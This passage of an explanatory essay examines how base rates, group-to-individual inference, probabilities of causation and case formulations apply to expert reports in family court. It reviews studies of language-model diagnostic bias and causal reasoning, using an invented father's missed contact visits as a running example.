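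### Changing only the group label

The opposite mistake is to let a person's group change the diagnosis without good reason. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, tested ten models for this with 1,152 invented cases. Each case began with a line giving the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, age, income, level of English and type of area. Each clinical description was repeated word for word with different opening lines. The models had to name the single most likely diagnosis.

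When the description clearly met the criteria for anorexia, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. When it was ambiguous, the label mattered a great deal:

| Patient in the ambiguous cases | Depression | Anorexia |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Black | 62% | 15.6% |
| Latin American origin | 71% | 7.4% |
| Male | 49.1% | 29.8% |
| Female | 37.4% | 17.5% |

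All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black than in white patients. Low income and limited English also made depression a more likely diagnosis, though by much less.

Some conditions really are more common in some groups, but the results for gender count against the idea that the models were just applying Bayes' rule. Anorexia is much more common among women, so a model that used real base rates would have diagnosed it more often in women, but these models diagnosed it more often in men. However, the models had to give one answer. If two diagnoses were almost tied, a small effect of the label could have changed the answer, so the large differences don't show that the models' underlying estimates were far apart. The models were widely used ones, up to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones may do better.

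Contested court cases are more likely to resemble the ambiguous descriptions than the clear ones. The father-to-mother swap for detecting slanted summaries works here too, if the assessor asks for the classification several times with each version. If the classification changes between versions, the assessor shouldn't use it to support an explanation unless evidence about that group justifies the difference.

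### Giving the arithmetic to a separate program

One way to deal with missing base rates is to have a separate program calculate the probabilities instead of the language model. *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for medical consultations in which the language model only handles the conversation, turning each of the patient's answers into a structured entry such as "fever: yes, likely". A separate program stores the base rate of each disease and how often each symptom occurs with it. After every answer, this program applies Bayes' rule and picks the next question likely to be most informative. It gives a diagnosis only when one disease passes a set probability.

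The main advantage for a court would be that anyone could inspect the numbers. If an expert used a base rate from a psychiatric hospital for a man referred by a contact centre, the other side could replace it and see how the answer changed. In simulated consultations, small models paired with the program beat larger models working alone, even when the larger model had supplied the program's probabilities. The improvement therefore seems to come from doing the calculation separately and not from better medical knowledge.

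Kesmen and colleagues tested the system on simulated patients, with a fixed list of diseases to choose from. The program took its probabilities mainly from about a million synthetic patient records. No comparable records exist of fathers' attachment styles and their reasons for missing visits. A language model could supply estimates, but the program would then turn those guesses into a precise-looking percentage.

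The program also assumes that, once the disease is known, the signs are independent of one another. This is a serious problem for life histories, because neglect, depression and anger at officials often occur together. Suppose that 20% of fathers at the contact centre have avoidant attachment, and that each of these three signs is twice as common among them. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 8 and raise the probability to 67%. If the three always occur together, they amount to one sign, and the probability is only 33%. An assessor who lists several related facts in support of a diagnosis can make the same mistake without any software.

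### What to ask for

When a report classifies someone, the reader should first ask what group the assessor compared that person with. The assessor could compare Mr K with all fathers, with fathers whose visits a court supervises, or with fathers who work nights. A narrower group resembles him more closely, but there will be less research on it. The report should name the group and explain the choice.

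The reader then needs that group's base rate and its source. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) points out that it is often difficult to measure precisely how common an illness is. The assessor can try both a low and a high figure. If between 2% and 10% of referred families will see serious harm, the flag's positive predictive value is between 8% and 31%, so most flagged families are false alarms at either rate.

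Finally, the reader needs to know how often the method misses people with the condition and how often it flags people without it. An accuracy figure such as 90% is not enough, because a method that never flagged any of the 1,000 families would be 95% accurate. Both rates should be measured on people similar to the person assessed and, if a language model made the classification, with the same model version and similar instructions.

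All of these figures are missing for Mr K. Suppose again that 20% of fathers at the centre have avoidant attachment, and that 60% of them miss at least half their visits, compared with 40% of the other fathers. His absences would then raise the probability that he has avoidant attachment from 20% to 27%. Real figures could be higher or lower, but the draft gives no reason to think that missed visits are much stronger evidence than this.

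## Deciding what caused one person's act

Even if an interview showed that Mr K has an avoidant attachment style, the draft could be wrong about why he missed the visits. Many people with that style keep their appointments, and those who miss one may have done so for another reason, such as a car breaking down. Confirming the style wouldn't prove that neglect caused it or that it caused the missed visits.

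### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Researchers can find out whether childhood neglect makes fathers more likely to miss visits by comparing many fathers who were neglected with similar fathers who weren't. That comparison can't show whether neglect caused Mr K to miss these visits, because no one can observe what he would have done if he hadn't been neglected.

Statisticians distinguish the effects of causes from the causes of effects. Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg (2014) write in *Fitting Science Into Legal Contexts* that most science deals with the effects of causes, using randomised experiments and observational studies, while inferring the causes of effects needs its own framing and possibly different data. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, treats them as entirely different problems. An employer can predict how a new shift rota will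 affect fathers' attendance at visits by changing the rota for some of them and comparing their attendance with that of the others. Explaining why one father missed a visit last March requires reasoning about what he would have done if things had been different, which is called counterfactual reasoning. Dawid thinks this is probably unavoidable, and that researchers have underestimated how hard it is to do properly.

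A report can easily move from a general association to a claim about what caused one person's behaviour. It may say, correctly, that "research shows that childhood neglect is associated with poor engagement", and then say that Mr K's poor engagement stems from his childhood neglect. The research supports the first statement but does not establish the cause of Mr K's poor engagement.

### From the group to the individual

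*Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* (Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin, 2014) distinguishes framework evidence, which describes what research has found about people or things in general, from diagnostic evidence, which applies those findings to the case in court. An expert gives framework evidence by explaining how neglect can affect adult relationships, and diagnostic evidence by saying that neglect kept Mr K away.

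Diagnostic evidence needs a sound framework, but even when the framework is sound, experts may not be able to apply it to an individual. Eyewitness research is the clearest example. Psychologists know a great deal about what makes witnesses unreliable, such as the presence of a weapon, but almost all of them agree that this research doesn't let an expert say whether a particular witness is mistaken, or how likely that is as a percentage.

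Psychiatrists and clinical psychologists, by contrast, apply general knowledge to individual patients every day. Faigman and colleagues found that courts usually let them do the same when they testify, "without a second thought". The exceptions mostly involve newer theories. In 1982, for example, Minnesota's highest court rejected testimony about rape trauma syndrome because the jury had to decide what had happened in that case, not how most people react to rape. A Massachusetts appeal court later allowed general testimony about battered woman syndrome, provided the expert did not diagnose the victim.

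American courts separate the two questions most clearly in lawsuits over toxic chemicals. A woman who blames her leukaemia on dry-cleaning fluid must first prove general causation, meaning that the fluid can cause leukaemia at the dose she received. She must then prove specific causation, which according to *Differential Etiology* means that the exposure more likely than not caused her own illness. Experts usually show this by listing the possible causes and ruling out the others. Faigman and colleagues counted 17 federal cases before *Daubert* that discussed both kinds of causation in substance, and 512 afterwards. But they complain that judges seldom examine the evidence on specific causation closely once a plaintiff has proved general causation.

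The general research must also be about the behaviour being explained, as the full-moon example in *Daubert* illustrates. In *United States v. Carmel* (1986), the court excluded expert evidence that compulsive gambling had left a man unable to stop himself committing fraud, because the research didn't show that gamblers also lose control over whether they commit offences such as fraud.

Faigman and colleagues also consider experts who never find out whether they were right. They suggest that courts could check whether such an expert followed an agreed procedure and count departures from it as a kind of error. This is better than no check, but an expert can follow every step and still name the wrong cause.

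An assessor could avoid the problem by giving only framework evidence and leaving the judge to apply it, but some courts won't accept this. In one North Carolina case, the judges upheld the exclusion of an eyewitness expert partly because he had not interviewed the witnesses. English family courts ask for a "likely explanation", which is diagnostic evidence about the individual case. Fisher, Faigman and Appelbaum point out in *Toward a Jurisprudence of Psychiatric Evidence* that the same rules of evidence cover both types, although the scientific considerations are very different. So the assessor will often have to say something about the individual, and should know how far the general research supports it.

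### The probability of causation

The probability of causation is the probability that an event that followed a suspected cause would not have happened without it. Group data rarely give an exact figure, but they can limit it to a range. Tian and Pearl derived the limits in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000).

Suppose a large study found that fathers who were neglected as children miss 30% of their contact visits, and other fathers miss 20%. (These figures are invented.) Suppose also that the two groups are otherwise alike. Then, if the neglected fathers missed 30 of 100 arranged visits, they would have missed 20 without the neglect.

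Neglect caused at least 10 of the 30 absences (33%), because at most 20 would have happened without it.

But neglect may have caused more than 10 of the absences. Perhaps some fathers attend because their own parents neglected them and they are determined to do better. In the extreme case, the 20 visits that fathers would have missed without the neglect are all among the 70 they attended. Neglect would then have caused all 30 absences and prevented 20 others. The study's results would be the same. The probability of causation is therefore between 33% and 100%.

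In general, if p1 is the risk among people exposed to the suspected cause and p0 is the risk among people who weren't:

lower bound = (p1 − p0) / p1, or 0 if that is negative

upper bound = (1 − p0) / p1, or 1 if that is larger

The upper bound is below 100% only when the outcome is common in both groups. If neglected fathers missed 90% of visits and others 60%, the bounds would be 33% and 44%. Neglect would then probably not be the cause of a given absence, even though it raises the risk by half, as in the first example.

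Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow these bounds without a different kind of data or stronger assumptions. A study of a million fathers would measure the 30% and the 20% more precisely, but the range would still be 33% to 100%. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) extends the proof to causes and outcomes with more than two values, such as a visit that a father attends, cuts short or misses.

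Because the range runs from 33% to 100%, the finding about neglect can't by itself rule out neglect as the cause or meet the civil standard of proof, which requires a probability above 50%. American courts have often required the risk among exposed people to be more than double the risk among others, because the lower bound is then above 50%. Tian and Pearl call this test conservative, because the true probability may be above 50% even when the risk is less than double.

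### What the assumptions do

The bounds assume that neglected fathers would have behaved like the other fathers if they hadn't been neglected. Statisticians call a failure of this assumption confounding. Neglected children are more likely to grow up poor, for example, and poor fathers may live further from the centre or be unable to refuse night work. If poverty would have led the neglected fathers to miss 27% of visits even without the neglect, the lower bound falls from 33% to 10%.

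Confounding can also hide a cause. Tian and Pearl show this with an invented lawsuit over a painkiller. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people who took the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who didn't, so the drug seems to add very little risk. In a separate survey of 2,000 people who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 users and 28 of the 1,000 non-users died, so the drug looks safer still. But the trial implies that if none of the 2,000 had taken the drug, 1.4% of them, or 28 people, would have died. The 28 non-users who died already account for all of those deaths, so both users who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability of causation is 100%. The trial figures alone would have given a lower bound of 12.5%.

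Tian and Pearl chose these numbers to illustrate the point, and real data are never so neat. Nobody can assign childhood neglect at random, so this method won't help with the draft's explanation. But a contact centre could vary its visiting times at random and learn something about shift work.

A stronger assumption, called "no prevention", turns the range into a single number. Under this assumption, the suspected cause never stops the outcome from happening, so no father attends a visit because he suffered neglect. The probability of causation is then exactly the lower bound, which is 33% for neglect. Assuming that neglect can only do harm therefore doesn't help the draft, because a given absence is twice as likely to have happened anyway as to have been caused by neglect.

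A study can sometimes show that neglect makes some fathers more determined to attend, but no study can show that it never does, because that depends on what particular men would have done with different childhoods. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2016), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, warn that answers about the causes of effects are typically sensitive to "arbitrary and untestable assumptions". Here, the figure is 33% if we assume that neglect never makes a father more determined to attend, but it might be 100% without that assumption.

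More facts about the people in the study can help. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, showed how to use them to narrow the bounds. Suppose that half the fathers in each group work nights, and that the overall rates hide a difference:

| | Neglected fathers miss | Other fathers miss | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night workers | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Day workers | 10% | 20% | 0% |
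| All fathers | 30% | 20% | 33% |

Neglect is now more likely than not to be the cause of an absence by a father who works nights. The study doesn't support that conclusion for fathers who work days, and it shows that neglect sometimes prevents their absences. The statement "neglected fathers miss more visits" is equally true in both versions of the study, so an assessor who has read only that statement can't tell which version applies.

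### What Mr K's own record adds

Mr K missed four of the five visits that followed a night shift and one of the five that didn't. The same formulas apply, with his own visits in place of a group of fathers:

| | Childhood neglect | Night shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the figures | Invented study of many fathers | Mr K's ten visits |
| Absence rate with the suspected cause (p1) | 30% | 80% |
| Absence rate without it (p0) | 20% | 20% |
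| Lower bound | 33% | 75% |
| Upper bound | 100% | 100% |
| Exact value if the cause never prevents an absence | 33% | 75% |

If we take the rates at face value, an absence after a night shift was more likely than not caused by the shift, with or without the "no prevention" assumption. In the invented study, no amount of research could support the same conclusion about neglect.

This evidence is stronger than the study of neglect because it compares Mr K with himself, not with men who differ from him in many ways. His childhood, his daughter and his journey were the same for every planned visit, so none of these can explain why he came on some days and not on others. People reason like this in ordinary life too. Tian and Pearl point out that few of us would take aspirin for a headache if we didn't believe it had relieved our earlier ones.

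They also show that a person's own history can make group figures misleading. In their drug example, Mr B has survived without the painkiller and is thinking of starting it. The survey suggests a 0.2% risk of death and the trial suggests 1.6%. Neither figure is right for him, because he belongs to the group of people who avoided the drug and lived. His risk could be as high as 3.1%.

The figures for Mr K have serious weaknesses, though, and an assessor should put them in the report next to the 75%.

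The most obvious problem is that there were only ten visits. If his five absences had fallen at random, at least four would have followed a night shift about 10% of the time. If he had missed one more of the visits that didn't follow a night shift, the lower bound would have been 50%, just short of more likely than not. The count also has to be right. If the assessor had wrongly counted the centre's two cancellations as absences, and neither followed a night shift, the lower bound would have been 46%.

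Patterns are also easy to find if someone looks for enough of them. Suppose an assessor asks a language model to compare the absences with ten unrelated factors, such as rain, paydays and football matches, each present before half the visits. There is about a two in three chance that at least one will match the absences as well as the night shifts do. Night shifts are a much more plausible reason than football, which counts in their favour, but the assessor should still report how many patterns they or the model tried.

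Confounding can occur within one person's life too, for instance if Mr K chose to work before the visits he dreaded. The assessor can check this by finding out who set the rota. The shifts were close to random with respect to the visits if his employer fixed them months ahead without knowing the visit dates, but not if he swapped into them the day before.

The comparison also assumes that Mr K stayed much the same throughout. Tian and Pearl think this is reasonable for a patient's genes and physical characteristics, but less so for an economy, where circumstances change all the time. A father's attitude to contact is probably somewhere in between. If the angry exchange with the social worker came halfway through the ten visits, and most of the night shifts came after it, that exchange could explain the pattern. Missing one visit may also make the next one harder to face.

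Even taken at face value, the record suggests that the shifts caused only about three of the five absences. One absence didn't follow a shift. He would probably have missed one of the other four anyway, since he missed one in five of the visits that didn't follow a shift. The shifts may have caused more than three if they also got him to visits he would otherwise have missed.

Evidence that the night shifts caused the missed visits doesn't rule out childhood neglect as a cause too. Two causes can both be necessary for the same event, so their probabilities of causation don't have to add up to 100%. Mr K finds contact hard, and perhaps with a happier childhood he would have gone to the centre even after a night's work. In that case, he would have attended if either the shift or the neglect had been absent. Neglect can't be the whole explanation, because it preceded every visit and he attended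 half of them. To show that it played a part, the assessor needs evidence about Mr K himself, such as his own account of those mornings.

Lawyers and psychologists may also use "cause" to mean something that was enough to produce an outcome, whether or not it was necessary. Tian and Pearl define the probability of sufficiency as the chance that a suspected cause would have produced the outcome in a case where both were absent. This probability is between 12.5% and 37.5% for neglect in the invented study, and between 75% and 100% for the night shifts in Mr K's record. Neglect could have been necessary for some absences, but it would usually not have been enough to keep away a father who would otherwise have come.

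### Do models reason well about causes?

A language model can do the arithmetic above if an assessor gives it the counts, but it is less clear whether it will identify the need for a comparison in a causal claim without help.

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tested this with six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read a short clinical passage and a claim, then decided whether the claim followed from the passage, contradicted it or did neither. In one example, 8 of 20 wounds healed within 14 days of treatment with a silver cream, and the claim was that the cream speeds up healing. The passage reports no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many wounds would have healed without the cream.

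The answers varied between runs. In one run, a model rejected the claim because there was no control group. In another run with the same input, it accepted the claim because 40% of the wounds had healed. On average, 84% of the runs on a causal question gave the most common answer, the lowest agreement of the four types of reasoning tested.

The researchers also asked the models directly whether a result like this, without a comparison group, proves that a treatment works. Five of the six, all but the small model Llama 3.2, gave the right answer at least 95% of the time. The models could state the rule but often didn't apply it when a claim sounded plausible. The draft about Mr K has the same flaw, since it makes no comparison with other fathers.

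Average accuracy on the causal questions was 49%, but this figure is doubtful, partly because there were only ten questions, all built from templates. The answer key also counts an unsupported causal claim as *contradicting* the passage, while the paper's discussion of the silver cream treats "neither" as correct. A model that sensibly answered "neither" may have lost marks. The inconsistency between runs is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the key.

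A follow-up paper, *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025), tested a procedure that required four models to check, for causal claims, whether the cause came before the effect, whether there was a comparison, and whether something else could explain the result. Accuracy on 20 causal questions ranged from 19% to 68% without the procedure, depending on the model and the wording, and from 60% to 98% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Some of this gain may not come from better reasoning, since the procedure also specified how to label an unsupported claim. But an assessor can easily try similar instructions, such as telling a model to state, for every causal sentence it writes, how often the outcome occurred when the suspected cause was absent, and to say so if the file doesn't show this.

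In the follow-up, the system had to classify each question by the kind of reasoning it needed before answering. It misclassified about a fifth of the questions about conflicting evidence, and nearly a quarter of those about risk, as questions about cause. An assessor who asks a model which of two accounts of a row is better supported might get an explanation of why the row happened instead.

Other researchers test counterfactual reasoning directly with puzzles about made-up events, so that a model can't rely on what it has read about real ones. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) cites CounterBench, a set of such puzzles from 2025 on which models did little better than chance. In an example from *FLEx* (2026), an event called Blorn causes Fizo, and either one is enough to cause Plim, which leads through several steps to Jext. The model is told that Plim happened and asked whether Jext would still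 have happened if something had prevented Fizo. The correct answer is yes, because Blorn must have happened and can cause Plim directly. The model reasoned that Fizo would have happened anyway, which ignores the question's premise. It concluded that Jext would still occur, but then answered "no".

A model could make the same mistake with Mr K. If asked whether he would have attended without the night shift, it might describe a father who doesn't usually work nights. It should instead remove only the shift and keep everything else about Mr K and that morning the same.

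Most of these results come from models from 2024 and 2025, and the best current models probably solve such puzzles much more reliably. Researchers have also moved on to harder tests. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) examines where models' counterfactual reasoning fails, and *ACED-Bench* (2026) examines how models working as agents gather causal evidence and act on it.

Even a high score on tests like these would leave much unknown about how well a model would do an assessor's work, because the questions differ from that work. Like the vignettes in tests of diagnosis, the clinical passages and the puzzles supply the relevant facts, and nobody disputes them. In practice, Mr K may deny that he was neglected while his sister says he was, and the assessor has to decide whom to believe before reasoning about causes. Also, the right response to most of the clinical questions about cause was to refuse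 the causal claim, so a model could do well on them by being cautious, without being able to find the true cause when the evidence does point to one.

A fairer test would use real cases in which researchers could check an explanation against later events. For example, they could collect the files of fathers who missed visits while working nights and then moved to day shifts. They could give a model only the earlier part of each file, ask it why the father was missing visits, and compare its answer with whether he began attending after the change. Some fathers would start attending for unrelated reasons, so this check would be imperfect, but it would still be better than comparing the model's answer with the experts' own conclusions.

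## Building a case formulation, and what comparisons with clinicians measure

Mr K's file suggests several possible causes for his absences, including the night shifts, his childhood and his row with the social worker. A clinician would usually bring these together in a case formulation. Language models can write a formulation in seconds. Researchers have mostly judged these by asking clinicians to score them or by comparing them with formulations that clinicians wrote.

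### The five Ps

Many clinicians sort what they know about a person under five headings that begin with P. Macneil, Hasty and colleagues (2012), in *Is diagnosis enough to guide interventions in mental health?*, explain what belongs under each. For Mr K, the headings might look like this:

| Heading | What belongs there | Entry for Mr K | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting problem | The difficulties, and how they affect the person's life | He missed 5 of the 10 visits the centre offered | Attendance record and the centre's emails |
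| Predisposing factors | Whatever made the person vulnerable, such as trauma or a family history of illness | Childhood neglect, past depression, perhaps an avoidant attachment style | File notes for the first two; nobody has assessed the third |
| Precipitating factors | Events that came before the problem and may have set it off | Night shifts, the angry exchange with a social worker | The rota and a case note, which establish that these happened but not that they kept him away |
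| Perpetuating factors | Whatever keeps the problem going | Night work, if it continues; dread of the next visit after missing one | Guesses, because nobody has asked him |
| Protective factors | Strengths and supports | He came to 4 of the 5 visits that didn't follow a night shift | Attendance record and rota |

The scheme makes gaps easy to spot. The model's draft gives a presenting problem, with the wrong count, and traces it to predisposing factors, but has nothing under the other three headings. To fill in "precipitating", an assessor has to look at the days before each absence, and will probably identify the rota as a trigger.

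But a reader can easily miss that an assessor who lists childhood neglect as a predisposing factor is claiming that it made the absences more likely, even if she never writes "because". The scheme doesn't require her to compare Mr K with anyone else, or to ask what he would have done without the neglect. She could also fill in every row for almost anyone, since most people have had painful experiences and are under some stress now. Spencer (2024), in *Case Formulation in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Psychosis*, describes the five Ps as a generic framework without an established evidence base, although NHS services increasingly use it.

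### How far clinicians agree on formulations

Six psychoanalysts spent three years trying to agree on case formulations, but agreed on very few. Philip Seitz, who reported the work in 1966, blamed the failure partly on their habit of making complicated inferences and trusting their intuitions without checking them.

Later studies found more agreement between therapists, but mainly on the simpler parts of a formulation. Bieling and Kuyken (2003) reviewed the research on cognitive therapy, which treats people by changing their beliefs and habits of thought, and called the evidence for agreement "modest, at best". Therapists agreed well when describing a case but less well when inferring its underlying causes. *How reliable are case formulations?* (Flinn, Braham and das Nair, 2014) reviewed 18 studies of several kinds of therapy, in which about 550 people wrote or rated formulations. Agreement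 ranged from almost none to nearly perfect. In cognitive therapy, it was again higher for visible difficulties than for theories about their causes.

In *The reliability and quality of cognitive case formulation* (2005), 115 therapists used the same standard diagram to formulate the same case. According to Spencer, they agreed well on the presenting problems, moderately on what was easy to infer, such as how the patient coped, and poorly on what was hard to infer, such as the patient's underlying assumptions. Three assessors reading Mr K's file would probably all list the missed visits and the row with the social worker. They would be much less likely to agree that he expects people he loves to reject him, the kind of belief an attachment explanation relies on.

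Clinicians don't always agree on descriptions either. In one of the studies that Flinn and colleagues reviewed, 118 participants read about fictional children, and agreement on the children's main problems was only 30% to 43%.

Some of the higher figures come from averaging clinicians' ratings, which removes much of the difference between individuals. In a 1995 study of therapists rating patients' underlying beliefs, agreement was 0.76 between the average ratings of groups of five therapists, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.46 between single therapists. A court usually hears from one or two assessors, so 0.46 is the more relevant figure. It is close to the kappas for competency and sanity opinions, although the two statistics aren't strictly comparable.

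There is little evidence on how well clinicians agree when they use the five Ps. Spencer, who extended the review to 32 studies, concluded that clinicians agreed more when they used simple frameworks like this one. But only three of the studies used such frameworks, and they measured different things. In one, clinicians' formulations matched an expert's 22% of the time. In another, the high figure measured how well raters agreed on dividing finished formulations into separate ideas, not whether two clinicians would have had the same ideas.

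Clinicians can also agree because they share a stereotype. In a 1993 study that Spencer describes, some psychoanalysts read transcripts of a patient's therapy and others formulated the case without them, to find out how much agreement came from the patient's words and how much from what analysts tend to say about anyone. The researchers concluded that analysts needed the text to reach agreement that was specific to the case. An assessor can try something similar by giving a language model only the facts that a father was neglected as a child and has missed half his visits, asking why he missed them, and comparing the answer with the one it gave after reading the whole file. If both answers are avoidant attachment, the rest of the file may have contributed very little.

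Even full agreement wouldn't show that a formulation was correct. Flinn and colleagues doubt whether anyone can test this scientifically, particularly because some clients go along with any credible formulation. If the assessor asks Mr K whether the attachment explanation fits, he may say yes because it sounds wise, or because he wants to please the assessor, who will be writing to the judge.

Treatment could provide a better test, since a therapist who has found the real cause should help the patient more by working on it. The evidence so far is mixed. Spencer cites a 2020 meta-analysis of therapy for psychosis, in which hallucinations, but not delusions, improved more with treatment based on a formulation than with other treatment. Spencer's analysis of a clinical trial found a tentative sign that patients benefited less if therapists worked on a formulation of the patient's whole life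 history early in therapy. Such a formulation might still be true, but these results give no reason to assume that it is.

### Scoring formulations written by models

Psychiatrists at an NHS trust in Leicestershire published one of the first direct comparisons of formulations by doctors and a language model in 2025. They gave each of 20 trainees and other junior doctors one of three invented case histories and a guide to writing a formulation. ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, received the same guide and wrote three formulations of each case. A consultant psychiatrist scored all the formulations on 18 items, for a maximum of 36 points, without knowing their source.

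The doctors scored 8.3 points higher than the model on average. Most of the gap, 6.3 points, was for content, because the model left out more of the history. The other 2 points were for connecting the facts into an account, and that difference was not statistically significant. With only nine formulations from the model, this doesn't mean it connected the facts as well as the doctors did. The model took less than ten seconds per formulation, and the doctors took an average of 52 minutes. Two of the doctors' formulations included details that weren't in the history, and none of the model's did.

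Formulations scored higher if they were clear, relevant and plausible. In one, the model traced a man's low self-esteem to his critical, distant father. Because the man was fictional, the consultant could judge whether this explanation was sensible but not whether it was true, and so was scoring what this report calls rationales.

Yokotani (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs Based on Meta-Analysis Papers Improve the Quality of Case Formulation*, used a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. A psychologist wrote 25 short accounts of stressed parents, adapted from Japanese parenting blogs. In one, a mother asks for respite care, admits to having thought about killing her disabled son, and finds that the authorities have taken him into protective custody. The model formulated every case in four set-ups: with basic instructions, with instructions to personalise the text, with findings from a database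 built on 1,544 research abstracts, and with both additions. One human expert also formulated all 25 cases. Another psychologist then scored the 125 texts from 1 to 7:

| | Basic model | Personalised | With research | With both | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Correctness | 4.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Completeness | 4.6 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
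| Feasibility | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

With research findings added, the model was rated higher than the expert on correctness and completeness. But "correctness" was one psychologist's opinion of the text, and nobody knew what had caused these parents' difficulties. The rater may also have recognised the expert's texts because they were much shorter.

The same rater also checked each text for 18 components of a good formulation. Only 4 of the 125 texts included perpetuating factors, and none mentioned the parent's childhood. The model with research findings scored 6.1 out of 7 for completeness, but none of its 25 texts included a perpetuating factor. The texts read more like supportive letters to the parents than analyses of causes, and the human expert deliberately left out material that a parent might find hard to take in. This may be good practice in therapy, but it makes the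 scores weak evidence of how well either the model or the expert would explain a parent's behaviour to a court.

The added research also raises the problem of applying group findings to one person. In the case of the boy in protective custody, the model wrote that fathers' depression affects children's behaviour. That may be true in general, but all we know about this father is that he cried quietly when he heard the news. A reader could easily take the model's statement as a finding about him.

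In *Evaluating strengths, limitations, and future directions of ChatGPT in psychological analysis*, Buattini and Barjami (2026) gave a customised GPT-4 the manual for an Italian method of formulation and transcripts of interviews with ten people who had no history of psychological disorder. The method separates a person's early emotional vulnerabilities, such as feeling unloved, from the habits the person develops to avoid that pain. GPT-4 used the right terms and worded its conclusions cautiously ("this may suggest"), but it often mistook the habits for the vulnerabilities. For example, it inferred a deep sense of unworthiness from behaviour such as asking a sibling for help with a bill. The draft about Mr K makes much the same mistake when it treats missed visits as a sign of avoidant attachment, and fluent use of the vocabulary makes such mistakes harder to notice.

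For *AI meets psychology* (Tan, Cervin and colleagues, 2025), five experienced clinical psychologists rated seven models' answers to questions about three cases. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better on structured tasks, such as deciding how long sessions should be, than on integrating the information in a case. No model was consistently good.

### Causal graphs from 46 intake sessions

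*InsightFlow* (Gupta, Adhikary and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of the causes that clinicians and a model identify. It used transcripts of 46 first therapy sessions, averaging about 1,800 words. Clinicians turned each transcript into a causal graph, a diagram with a point for each factor and arrows from causes to effects. The graphs covered four of the five Ps, omitting protective factors, which patients seldom mentioned in a first session.

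For a man addicted to heroin, for example, the clinicians began with the presenting problems, such as family conflict and the risk of losing his home. They drew arrows to these problems from his heroin use, then arrows to his heroin use from boredom, an absent parent and a nearby dealer. The dealer's usual route passed the man's home, so they added the route as a cause of the dealer being nearby. They stopped when they found no further causes in the transcript.

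The model was Llama-3 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. It first listed the factors under the four headings. The software then prompted it with pairs of factors from different headings, one pair at a time, and asked whether the first caused the second. If the output was "true", the software drew an arrow.

Two clinicians worked separately on each transcript, so the researchers could compare the model's graph with each clinician's and the clinicians' graphs with each other. They scored the similarity of two graphs from 0 to 1:

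| | The two clinicians | Model and first clinician | Model and second clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 23 sessions | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Other 23 sessions | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| All 46 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Overall, the model's graphs resembled the clinicians' graphs nearly as much as those resembled each other. But the results differed between the two halves, which had different pairs of clinicians. By this measure, the model did as well as a clinician only in the first half, where the clinicians' graphs had little in common and the model's were slightly closer to each of them than they were to each other. In the second half, the clinicians' graphs were clearly closer to each other than to the model's.

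This score also compares only the shapes of the graphs, such as how many arrows meet at each point. Suppose one assessor draws "neglect → fear of closeness → missed visits" for Mr K and another draws "night shift → exhaustion → missed visits". Both graphs are chains of three points, so they would get a perfect score of 1, although the assessors give entirely different causes.

The researchers therefore also compared the wording of the factors, using software that gives phrases with similar meanings a high score. The two clinicians' lists scored 0.81 against each other, and the model's lists scored 0.76 and 0.73 against theirs. To interpret these scores, we would need to know how similar the lists for two different patients are, which Gupta and colleagues don't report. Most patients in a first session talk about stress, sleep, family and mood, so even unrelated patients' lists could score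 highly. If they scored 0.65, a score of 0.75 would be much less impressive.

### Raters who didn't agree

Gupta and colleagues also asked psychology trainees and practitioners to rate the model's graphs from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including completeness, plausibility and usefulness. Their paper reports five raters in one place and three in another. The raters had between six months and four years of experience and didn't know where the graphs came from. The average scores were between 3.2 and 3.4, where 3 meant acceptable but in need of some refinement.

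However, the raters agreed only about as often as chance would predict, with kappa between −0.02 and 0.07 across the six qualities. Kappa can exaggerate disagreement when most scores are the same. In Buattini and Barjami's study, for example, two researchers agreed 90% of the time on one category and still had a kappa of zero, because nearly all the cases fell on one side. This may have happened here if most graphs got a 3. But even then, we still couldn't tell from the ratings which graphs were good, so an average of 3.3 is weak evidence that any particular graph is sound.

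### Why the model drew more causes

The model's graphs had more arrows than the clinicians' graphs. The clinicians tended to draw chains, in which A causes B and B causes C. The model often added an arrow from A straight to C, which formed a triangle. Its graphs averaged 1.06 triangles, compared with 0.40 and 0.14 for the clinicians.

Gupta and colleagues trace this to asking about one pair at a time. If someone asks whether Mr K's neglect caused his missed visits, "true" is a reasonable answer even if the neglect caused them only by making him afraid of closeness. On the graph, however, the extra arrow from neglect to missed visits means that neglect also keeps him away in some other way. A court could read that arrow as a further reason to blame his childhood.

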